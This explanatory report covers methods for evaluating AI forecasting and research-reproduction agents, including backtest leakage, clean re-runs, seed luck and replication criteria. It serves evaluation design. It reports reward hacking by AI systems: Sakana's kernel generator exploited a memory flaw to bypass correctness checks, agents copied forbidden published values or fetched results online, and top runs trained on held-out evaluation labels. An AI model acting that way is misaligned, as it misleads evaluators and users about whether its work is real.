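The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI systems and professional forecasters assign probabilities to future events. In spring 2026, 173 AI systems answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the AI systems couldn't copy them.

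Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best AI systems and scores them against the combined forecast of the professionals, with zero meaning equal performance. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it scored −0.26 in the latest tournament, where the professionals' lead was too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935).

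These results don't establish that the two teams are equally good. The 95% interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, a margin of about 3.6 points either way. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, narrowing it to one point would take about 1,300 shared questions, or 13 tournaments the size of the spring one.

ForecastBench, another live benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation.

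The systems look less impressive against a simpler baseline. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and the benchmark supplies the platform's current forecast, or price, with each question. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is somewhat harsh because that price was ten days more recent than the one supplied. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also scored no better than an agent that copied the older price would have. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, noted that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

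Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score on these questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed. The scale depends on the current pool of questions, which had become harder. An evaluator who compared an old published score with a new one could have mistaken the drop for a real decline.

### Scoring forecasts of events that have already happened

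Since questions about future events take time to settle, researchers often backtest. They ask a model about past events as if the date were earlier, and score the answers immediately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can reveal the answers.

A backtest can leak answers through its choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a model that knew they had resolved by a certain date.

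Search engines cause further leaks. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page about that year's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Correctly dated pages can also hint at later events, because the search engine ranks them using later data. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned articles on American politics, probably because of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

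A model's training data may extend past its stated cutoff, so its release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody adds newer information to its instructions. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Biden and Xi that month. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed the visit.

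*AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that beat the superforecasters in a backtest, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. Its developers acknowledged leaks in 1.65% of search results, and because the margin was only 0.003, even a few leaked answers could matter. They also ran a forward test against market prices, but its 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

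*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) is a better backtest. It dates all 287 of its questions to July 1, 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models it tests, and limits their searches to material published before that date. The agents did worse than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of the questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always gave 75% to the likelier answer would also do worse on about a quarter of them, so this result doesn't by itself show that the agents forecast poorly.

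### How many outcomes a verdict takes

Suppose that an agent predicts whether a price will rise or fall, and that its true hit rate is 55%, where guessing would get 50%. The evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of passing a guesser and an 80% chance of recognising the agent's skill. The standard formula for the number of independent outcomes is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 616.

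Collecting about 620 monthly outcomes would take over 50 years. With only five years of outcomes, the evaluator would have less than a one-in-five chance of recognising the skill. Detecting a bigger advantage, such as a 60% hit rate, would take only about 153 outcomes, or just under 13 years.

Economic data often come too slowly for such tests. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines whether language models that read old central-bank statements infer what happened next or remember it. A single year had too few outcomes to tell whether a model remembered individual quarters.

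Asking many questions at once is faster. FutureX is a live benchmark with weekly sets of questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that its results arrive about two weeks after submission and that three sets from September 2026 contained 74, 68 and 63 events. At 68 events a week, 620 outcomes would take about nine weeks. But one piece of news can decide many questions. If hits within a week had an average correlation of 0.05, 68 events would be equivalent to about 16 independent ones by the formula used earlier for AI judges, and the test would take about 40 weeks. Adding questions would help only slightly, because at that correlation a week's questions can't be equivalent to more than 20 independent ones, however many there are.

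### What waiting can miss or misjudge

Some failures appear only after the evaluation has ended. In McLean and Pontiff's data, returns in the first 12 months after the original sample periods were about the same as during them, so the average predictor would have passed a one-year test. The largest estimated falls came in the third and fourth years after publication, though yearly estimates are less certain than those for the whole period.

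A bold guess can also raise an agent's score for an entire test period. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an agent asked in September 2024 to forecast American politics in 2025. An honest agent would have allowed for either party winning the presidential election, but one that assumed a winner and answered every question accordingly would have had about an even chance of an excellent score. When many agents compete, the top of the ranking will probably include some that guessed this way and were lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new submission date for each, so that one election affects only one period.

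Sound work can look fragile because the world has changed. For example, a stock predictor may have been a correct finding even if traders have since competed away most of its returns. An investor should care about the whole 58% fall, whatever its cause, but someone judging the original research should give more weight to the 26% fall before publication. An evaluator can state in advance whether the work has to describe the world as it was or keep working as people respond to it.

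### What an evaluator can decide at the deadline

Few users can wait years to learn whether work holds up. With provisional acceptance, the evaluator approves the work for limited use at the deadline and sets a later date and the minimum score it must reach by then to keep the approval. The evaluator can reject clearly bad work straight away using checks that need no future outcomes, such as a private holdout or a careful backtest. How much use to allow depends on how easily decisions based on the work can be reversed. A company that builds a factory because of a sales forecast can't easily undo that, even if it stops using the forecast the next month.

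ForecastBench works similarly. A new system appears on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its automatically generated questions have settled, usually after about ten days, and can join the main leaderboard after 50 days. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the early rankings robust, but these rankings leave out the questions from prediction platforms, which often demand more judgement about unusual events. Dominus reports from the institute's own analysis that, even at 50 days, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on those questions stay there.

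An agent's own confidence can help if past outcomes have shown it to be reliable. CASP asks predictors to estimate the accuracy of their structures and has found these estimates consistently reliable for proteins, so a biologist can decide which predictions to use before any experiment is finished. Teams can also use such estimates to improve their submissions. A Chinese team that took several first places in the 2026 round generated candidates with several prediction programs and selected among them by estimated quality, as Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The overconfident agents in OWE-Bench would need a similar record of accurate estimates before their forecasts could justify even provisional acceptance.

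The evaluator should also decide beforehand how often to review the results. Five evenly spaced reviews, each using an ordinary two-sided 5% test, raise the overall chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%, so an evaluator who plans several reviews needs a stricter threshold at each one.

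## Running the submitted work again from scratch

An evaluator can start a clean re-run as soon as the agent hands in its work, without needing hidden cases or future outcomes. The re-run can expose results that depended on leftover files, a correction made by hand, or an earlier version of the code. Passing doesn't show that the code does the right thing, and sound work sometimes fails.

### How a clean re-run works

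*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses clean re-runs to grade AI agents that try to reproduce published science. Each of its 93 tasks takes one claim from one paper, and the papers cover 12 research areas, from antenna design to computational chemistry. The agent gets the paper, a description of the evidence it must produce and the simulation software that researchers in the field use. The agent then rebuilds the experiment and submits a code package with a single script that runs everything.

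The evaluator first records digital fingerprints of the submitted source files. It then deletes all generated outputs and anything else the agent left behind, starts a fresh copy of the software environment, and restores only the submitted package. It runs the submitted script within fixed limits on time and computing power, without access to the network or the private reference results. The evaluator itself records how long the script took and whether it finished or crashed, instead of relying on the agent's report. When the script ends, the evaluator makes the new outputs read-only and grades them.

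The network restriction stops the script from downloading an answer it was supposed to compute. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running GPT-5.4 that had to re-run a paper's code but found the data folder empty because of broken links. The agent could have repaired the links, but it searched the web for that paper's published results and submitted a figure from a different experimental condition.

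Only regenerated output counts, because a results file doesn't show where its numbers came from. In PaperBenchX, the agent can read the target values in the paper and could type them into a file. It could also write a script that prints the typed values during the re-run, so deleting old files isn't enough. Wu and colleagues therefore give credit for a reported quantity only if the re-run produces both the raw simulation output and the analysis that derives the quantity from it. The agent's report can help the grader find this evidence but can't replace it.

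The re-run procedure needs testing too. Wu and colleagues tried theirs on deliberately faulty submissions, including some with incomplete simulation logs, results copied from one experimental condition to another, or instructions to the grader to change the marks. They also accepted a task only after its expert-written reference solution passed a clean re-run. Without that step, a task might depend on a file that existed only on the expert's machine, and every agent would fail it.

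### Work that runs again and is still wrong

PaperBenchX scores each submission with a rubric, a weighted list of separately gradable requirements, and counts a paper as fully reproduced if the score is above 90%. Wu and colleagues tested ten configurations, each a model combined with the software that lets it act as an agent. The best, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers (14%) and had a mean score of 59%. For 71 of the 93 papers, no configuration achieved a full reproduction.

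The rubric divides the requirements into three stages, and the agents did much worse on the last.

| Stage | What earns credit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The right physical model, inputs and settings | 62.7% |
| Execution | Simulations that finish and leave complete records | 61.8% |
| Validation | Results that support the paper's claim | 42.9% |

Most submissions that did well on the first two stages, modelling and execution, still fell short of a full reproduction. Of the 304 that scored at least 80% on both, only 53 passed the 90% threshold overall.

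One task was to reproduce an edge coupler, a component that carries light onto an optical chip. The coupler is meant to work for both polarisations of light, and reproducing it took 39 different simulations. GPT-6 Astra's submission re-ran without trouble and earned full credit for execution, but only 41.9% for validation, partly because one simulation gave a coupling of just 0.0474 for one polarisation. Re-running the submission would produce the same wrong value. Kimi K3 had the highest modelling score on this task, but its final simulations returned "not a number". Wu and colleagues recommend checking one simulation of each kind before starting the full set.

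In another task, about a smartphone antenna, GPT-6 Astra listed a critical length among its parameters but never used it in the model. Opus 5's simulations for the same task met their numerical convergence tests, which means further refinement would hardly have changed the answer. Both submissions missed the paper's central result. Convergence shows that the software solved its equations accurately, but those equations may describe the wrong antenna.

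### How often published research code runs again

Human researchers' code often fails a clean re-run. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tried to re-run thousands of notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its output. Their automated process installed the software listed in each notebook's repository, ran the notebook and compared the new output with the old.

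| Stage reached | Notebooks | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Python notebooks with listed software requirements | 15,817 | 100% |
| All requirements installed | 10,388 | 66% |
| Ran without errors | 1,203 | 7.6% |
| Gave identical results | 879 | 5.6% |

The low overall figure mainly reflects code that no longer runs, since 73% of the notebooks that ran gave identical results. A difference in output isn't always serious, because a notebook may use data that has since been updated.

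*Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* reports that an earlier study of notebooks on the code-sharing site GitHub, by Pimentel and colleagues in 2019, found that 24.11% ran and 4.03% gave matching results. They ran the pieces of each notebook in the order its author had last used, which can differ from the order on the page and can change the results.

*A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2022) re-ran more than 9,000 files of code in the statistical language R that researchers had deposited with Harvard's data repository, allowing an hour per file. In a clean environment, 74% of the files failed. The failure rate fell to 56% after a program fixed common problems, such as references to folders on the author's own computer and libraries that the code used but didn't install. These figures measure only whether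 the code ran, and its output could still differ from the published results.

The rates don't reliably predict how many AI submissions would fail a clean re-run. The researchers' code was often years old, and the software it relied on had changed. An agent in PaperBenchX knows which environment the evaluator will use and can practise the re-run before handing in its work, so a failure there is better evidence of a real fault.

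Even so, some re-runs fail for reasons unrelated to the result. In one case that Nadgir and colleagues describe, a sound program crashed because its folder path exceeded a system limit of 108 bytes, and changing one setting fixed it. Automatic re-runs usually can't make such repairs, but a capable agent can. *ClaroAI-Bench* (2026) reports that an agent based on Claude Code reproduced 20 of 33 computational biomedical papers, or 61%. Samuel and Mietchen used a different set of papers, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that many failed re-runs can be repaired.

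### When the old answers are still in the files

Old outputs can also mislead an evaluation if they are present when the agent starts. CORE-Bench (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can re-run the code of published papers. In its hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code and data, installs the necessary software, runs the code and answers questions about the output. The grader checks the answers but does not re-run the agent's work.

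Agents struggled with this at first. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists CORE-Bench Hard scores of 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5, both using agent software supplied with the benchmark. The leaderboard's team declared the benchmark solved in December 2025. According to their notice on the benchmark's page, Claude Opus 4.5 had done far better with different agent software, especially after the team corrected some grading errors by hand. Nadgir and colleagues released a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026, on which the best agent answered all 39 tasks correctly and the next four missed one each.

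While preparing that version, Nadgir and colleagues searched the agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems. The researchers looked for shortcuts that let an agent read the answer from files that existed before it ran any code. Such an agent could answer correctly without ever getting the code to work, so a benchmark of this kind needs to delete old outputs before the agent starts, as well as before the evaluator's re-run.

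The perfect score is weak evidence of how often published research can be reproduced. CORE-Bench takes its papers from Code Ocean, a service that packages research code with the software it needs, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that this favours projects that already run.

### When the fault is in the checking code

A clean re-run will repeat a false pass if the checking code is faulty. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that uses language models to write faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system produced many versions of each kernel, tested whether their results were correct, and used the fastest that passed as examples for the next round. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that one kernel ran up to 381 times as fast as the same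 operation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and another up to 147 times. The median speed-up across all 250 tasks was 1.34 times.

The Twitter user @main_horse then tested the kernels and helped the company discover that its system had cheated. Lange and colleagues explain in the paper that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which allowed it to avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. A kernel that skips the check doesn't have to do the calculation, so it can appear extremely fast. In a statement that Halfacree (2025) quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised for the oversight and acknowledged that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

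Halfacree also reports that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Clearing the chip's memory between the two runs should prevent this. But if the company had re-run its kernels from scratch with the same faulty test code, it would probably have confirmed the false speed-ups. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using checking code written by someone else, or at least code the agent has never been able to practise against.

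Sakana said it had made its testing and timing code more robust. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a stricter benchmark that tests kernels with different starting values and input sizes and measures running time in several ways. The researchers also ran a newer version of their system on 200 of the original tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels that exploited loopholes had appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast as PyTorch.

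### Why the same seed repeats the same luck

Many programs, especially those that train models, use random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Two training runs with the same code, data and seed begin with the same random settings and process the data in the same order, so they end with almost the same result. A clean re-run that keeps the agent's seed can confirm that the agent got its score, but not that the method usually scores that well.

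Suppose an agent trains a model 20 times with different seeds. The method is the same each time, and the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run will look

1.87 × 0.3 ≈ 0.56 points

better than average. If the agent hands in that run with its seed, every clean re-run will show the same advantage. With new seeds, the expected advantage is zero. The average of five new runs has a standard error of 0.3/√5, or about 0.13 points, so it will usually fall within about 0.26 points of the method's true average.

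The size of the lucky gain depends on how many seeds the agent tried. It would be about 0.35 points for the best of 5 and 0.75 for the best of 100, so the evaluator can't correct every submitted score by subtracting 0.56 points. It is safer to require code that accepts a seed as input, and to choose several seeds after the agent submits the code. The evaluator should also check that changing the seed changes the run, since code can accept a seed and then ignore it.

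Rerunning training with new seeds is the right test for a claim about a training method. If the agent submits a finished model instead, the evaluator doesn't need to retrain it, because a model that came out well by luck may still be good. New test cases will show whether it is.

### How much identical agent runs differ

An AI agent's work also varies, even when its instructions stay the same. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, September 2026) reports on 584 runs of a single task, in which the agent tries to improve a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The researchers then re-run the delivered program outside the agent's reach and test it on a million flights the agent has never seen. The score is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, so guessing would score 0.5. The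 starting program scores 0.7148.

In the main part of the study, the researchers tested six pairings of agent software and model, running each 52 times under the same settings. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the typical standard deviation of scores within a pairing was 0.0107. The average scores of the six pairings differed by only 0.0095 from worst to best. Almost all the variation came from differences in the quality of the programs the agents wrote. When the researchers re-ran a sample of the delivered programs, the scores changed by no more than about 0.0002.

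This kind of luck can be useful. When the researchers simulated making three attempts and keeping the rule-following one that scored best on data available to the agents, the median score on the hidden flights rose by 0.0081. The gain was real because the hidden flights had played no part in choosing the program. But someone who ran one agent three times and another only once might wrongly conclude that the first agent was better.

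Some benchmarks require repeated runs for this reason. MLE-bench, which gives agents 75 Kaggle machine-learning competitions, requires at least three seeds, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note. In Terminal-Bench's benchmark of 70 scientific tasks, every model attempts each task three times. Here a new "seed" means the agent does the whole task again, which is different from re-running its finished code.

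Three runs are enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three rule-following runs from two pairings that used the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons. To estimate how many runs a reliable comparison needs, they use the approximation

n = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

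for each side, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary 5% test. Comparing a larger model with a smaller one from the same family, where the difference was 0.0091, would take about 21 runs of each. Distinguishing the best and worst agents on the smaller model, where it was 0.0039, would take about 113. A benchmark with many tasks has an advantage here, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out in the average.

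Choosing the run with the highest score also tends to select one that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs in the main part of the study broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five of the ten had trained on labelled data meant only for evaluation. The other five computed features from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict, so the prediction for one flight depended on the others. Without these ten runs, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

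All ten programs had passed a clean re-run. The forbidden data was part of the environment the agents were given, so a fresh copy contained it too. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how each program used the data and reading the suspicious cases. They suggest keeping the evaluation labels behind a scoring service so that agents can't train on them. A simple test can detect the other violation without anyone reading the code. The tester changes the rest of the batch and checks whether the prediction for a given flight changes.

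### What clean re-runs cost

A re-run can take as long as the original work. Across the 12 tasks that Wu and colleagues have made public, the limit for the re-run and grading ranges from 5 to 73 hours, and the agent's limit ranges from 5 to 72. A re-run can also be shorter than the original work, because it repeats only the final version and skips the time the agent spent reading the paper and fixing mistakes. In a robot navigation task, the agent has 18 hours and the evaluator needs no more than 7. But at the upper limit of 73 hours, five consecutive re-runs would take about 15 days. An evaluator with less time could re-run only the submissions that matter to a decision, such as the leading entries in a competition.

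Licensing makes some evaluations difficult for outsiders to re-run. Three of the 12 public tasks need commercial engineering software, for which outsiders need their own licence. Wu and colleagues could release the instructions and scoring details for these tasks, but not the software environment. Building the benchmark took experts with doctoral-level training more than 1,000 hours, or roughly ten hours per task.

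Re-running other people's research takes a lot of human time, which AI agents can reduce. Nadgir and colleagues had five people with data science degrees reproduce results from 20 papers, with a limit of three hours per attempt. Attempts without an AI agent took about 2.1 times as long as attempts with one, and five of the 25 unaided attempts ran out of time. In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, the agent needed no human help after setup. The researchers measured time but did not check whether the reproduced results were correct.

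Letting an agent repair the code it is re-running carries a risk. The same researchers' analysis of CORE-Bench runs found that agents that fixed a specific fault got the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that abandoned the original code and wrote their own. A rewritten program may also succeed where the submitted one would have failed, so the evaluator needs a record of every change to know which program produced the result.

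## Grading research by whether it can be replicated

A clean re-run can't show whether someone else would get the same result by following the written description or by collecting new data. Researchers call both of these tests "replication", but they measure different things. In a reimplementation, an agent rebuilds a published experiment from its description, and the evaluator treats the paper as correct and grades the agent. When a new team tests the same claim on new data or new physical samples, the result counts for or against the claim itself. A low score on a reimplementation benchmark is therefore not evidence that the papers are wrong, and a paper that any competent agent can rebuild may still report a fluke.

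### Rebuilding a paper from its description

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent gets each paper and some clarifications from its authors, but it may not look at their code. It has to write its own, including one script that runs all the experiments. The evaluator runs that script on a fresh machine, and an AI judge marks the code and results against a rubric that the agent never sees. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. The researchers wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper.

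Each rubric is a tree. The large branches are the paper's main contributions, which divide into smaller and smaller requirements. For each of the smallest requirements, the judge checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether its result matches the paper's. Every requirement has a weight relative to the others in the same branch, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

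Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a side experiment with weight 1. Each has three requirements: correct code (weight 1), a completed run (weight 1) and a matching result (weight 2). An agent's side experiment meets all three. Its main experiment has correct code and runs to the end, but gives a different result from the paper's. The main experiment then scores 2/4, or 50%, and the whole submission scores

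(3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 62.5%.

The agent gets 62.5% without reproducing the paper's main result. Starace and colleagues gave partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. Someone deciding whether to rely on the agent's work would need to see the score for matching results separately.

Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one submission, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini model as the judge. It grades each requirement separately, after picking out the ten most relevant files. On human-graded partial replications of five papers, it agreed with the human graders on 83% of requirements, compared with 48% for random verdicts. Its F1 score, which penalises both false passes and missed passes, was also 0.83. Grading with o3-mini cost about $66 per submission. A larger model, o1, had an F1 score of 0.84 but cost $830.

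Errors at that rate don't simply cancel out over hundreds of requirements. If the judge is wrong about 17% of the requirements that a submission meets and 17% of those it doesn't, and all have equal weight, a submission that meets 20% of them will score

0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17 ≈ 30%

on average, and a perfect one will score 83%. The ranking of agents would survive, but weak work would look better than it is and strong work worse.

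The best agent in the main 2025 test, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model led at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes on the fresh machine, where the limit was 12 hours, which suggests that many agents never ran the papers' full experiments.

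### High scores without running the code

Running o1 on one paper cost about $400 before grading, so Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev. It skips the run on a fresh machine and grades only whether the code looks correct. Agents then don't need a graphics chip, and grading costs about $10. The submission in the worked example would score 100% on this variant, because the code for both experiments was correct. For o1, scores on the two versions correlated at 0.48.

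The highest recent scores are on the Code-Dev variant. In August 2026, Qwen, the Chinese developer of a family of open models, reported 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. The comparable 2025 score is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, not the 21.0% on the full benchmark. Even that comparison is loose, because Qwen used a different judge, Claude Opus 4.6. A judge with the symmetrical 17% error rate above would give even perfect work only 83% on average, so the new judge either makes fewer mistakes or is more lenient. Qwen does not report how well the new judge agrees with experts.

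Some of the improvement may also come from memorization. The original code for almost all the papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that later models might have learned it in training.

Agents do much worse when they have to obtain the published numbers. *RECLAIM* (2026) gives agents a machine-learning paper and any code and data released with it. When they had to retrain a model, four agents fully recovered the reported number in only 15% to 27% of runs. The strongest agent achieved at least a partial result in 67% of runs and the weakest in 27%, so better agents made more progress but were not much more likely to finish. Success rates were considerably lower for papers released without code. On PaperBenchX, the best agent fully reproduced only 14% of the papers.

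Replication is difficult partly because papers often leave out details that a reader needs. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) gave agents tested code snippets taken from related papers. The snippets raised one o3-mini agent's average Code-Dev score on five PaperBench papers from 42.3% to 53.2%. For a simpler agent with the same model, they added 24 points on one paper and nothing on another. A reimplementation score therefore depends on how completely the paper describes its method as well as on the agent's skill.

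### Grading only the final number

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) divides 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks that each end in one or more numbers, and it uses neither a rubric nor an AI judge. One easy task is to count the stars in a catalogue that are within a certain distance and meet three other conditions; the answer is 864,268. One of the hardest is to write a method for calculating gravitational forces and measure its error, which might take an expert several weeks. The agent gets the data and a copy of the paper with the relevant values removed. It earns credit for a task only if every number is within a tolerance set by the paper's author.

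This makes grading easy and objective, but an agent that makes one small mistake in a long calculation gets no credit. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the seven models tested, completed 88% of the tasks but had an average score of 22%. Experts who read the logs found that agents replaced difficult methods with simplified ones or left out steps that the paper left implicit. Ye and colleagues note that people outside the field might not notice such errors, so a calculation that looks finished could easily pass an informal review.

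A correct number can also come from a guess. To measure this, the researchers had the agents answer without running code. The models got between 2% and 8% of the answers right, so remembered results could account for a noticeable part of a 22% score, though probably not most of it. When the researchers left the published values in the papers, some agents scored at least 15 to 20 points higher because they copied those values. They often copied after several failed attempts at the calculation, even though their instructions forbade copying.

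### Removing the code a piece at a time

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark for tasks that fall between re-running someone's code and rebuilding it from nothing. It takes the code of four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already rebuilt and deletes between one and five functions, which average 26 lines each. The agent reads the paper, with all numerical results removed, writes the missing functions and runs the experiments. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code gives.

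The best agent passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models passed almost none. Much of this drop is due to compounding. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of restoring any one function correctly, and the functions are independent, its chance of restoring two is 0.365², or 13.3%, and its chance of restoring five is under 1%. The measured 9.6% is a little lower than 13.3%, so making two new functions work together seems to have added a modest difficulty. Compounding also means that a small improvement on single functions can lead to a large one on whole experiments. At 90% per function, an agent would restore all five 59% of the time.

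Kim and colleagues also found that agents could often restore a single function without access to the paper, presumably because they could infer what the function had to do from the surrounding code. The paper mattered more when the researchers removed more code. A test with only one gap therefore provides little evidence of whether an agent can work from a scientific description.

Newer agents are much better at filling such gaps. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports on FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from Berkeley that deletes the main contribution from the code of 48 computer science papers. The agent has five hours and no internet access to write code that outperforms what was deleted. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 papers. Because an agent can use its own method, the benchmark tests whether it can solve the paper's problem, not whether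 it can rebuild the paper's solution. One advantage is that an agent can't pass just by recalling the published method.

### Whether published findings come out again

All of these benchmarks treat the published result as the correct answer, while human replication projects test whether it is correct. The replicators usually choose one claim from a paper, ask its authors for materials, and write down the method, sample size and criterion for success before collecting data. This last step, called preregistration, prevents them from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the answer they expect.

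In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published replications of 100 psychology studies from three leading journals. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Only 36% of the replications were significant in the same direction, and their average effect was about half the original size.

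Errington and colleagues found in 2021 that cancer biology was even harder to test. They planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50 experiments from 23. The team could not write a protocol for any of the 193 from the published description alone, and about a third of the original authors were unhelpful or did not reply. Each experiment cost about $53,000, and a replication took an average of 197 weeks, almost four years. Where the original paper had reported an effect, the median effect in the replication was 85% smaller. Of those effects, 40% replicated on a majority of five criteria, compared with 80% of the results in which the original had found no effect.

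The most recent large project is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to measure the credibility of the social and behavioural sciences. Its replication results, published in 2026, cover 274 claims from 164 papers. The replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counts equally. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

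The projects chose papers from particular journals and years, and could include only studies that someone was able to repeat, so these rates don't show that half of all published findings are false. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as success. The SCORE team applied thirteen criteria to its replications and got success rates from about 29% to 75%.

### Why criteria for success disagree

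Suppose an original study finds an effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, and a replication finds 0.1 with a standard error of 0.15. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and an estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The original estimate is significant because it is 2.5 standard errors from zero, but the replication estimate is not, at only 0.67.

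That doesn't mean that the two studies contradict each other. The luck in both contributes to the difference between them, so the difference has a standard error of

√(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25.

If both studies measure the same effect, the replication's estimate should fall within 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.25, that is, between 0.01 and 0.99, about 95% of the time. This range is the prediction interval, and it includes 0.1.

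A replicator can also pool the two estimates, giving each a weight of one over its squared standard error. The weights are 25 and 44.4, so the pooled estimate is

(25 × 0.5 + 44.4 × 0.1) / 69.4 ≈ 0.24,

with a standard error of 0.12, which is just significant. The table applies four criteria to this example and to the psychology replications. Patil, Peng and Leek calculated the prediction-interval figure for psychology in 2016, and the other figures come from the original project. The percentages cover slightly different subsets of the studies.

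| Criterion for success | Worked example | Psychology studies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Replication is significant in the same direction | Fails (p = 0.50) | 36% |
| Original estimate lies in the replication's 95% interval | Fails (−0.19 to 0.39) | 47% |
| Pooled estimate is significant | Passes (p = 0.04) | 68% |
| Replication lies in the 95% prediction interval | Passes (0.01 to 0.99) | 77% |

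Each of these criteria can mislead, though none is a mistake. The prediction interval is wide when the original study was small, so poor original evidence makes a claim harder to refute. In the example, a replication estimate of 0.02 would have passed. Pooling treats the original estimate as unbiased, but it often isn't, because journals prefer significant results. If the replication must be significant, a claim can fail just because the replication was too small.

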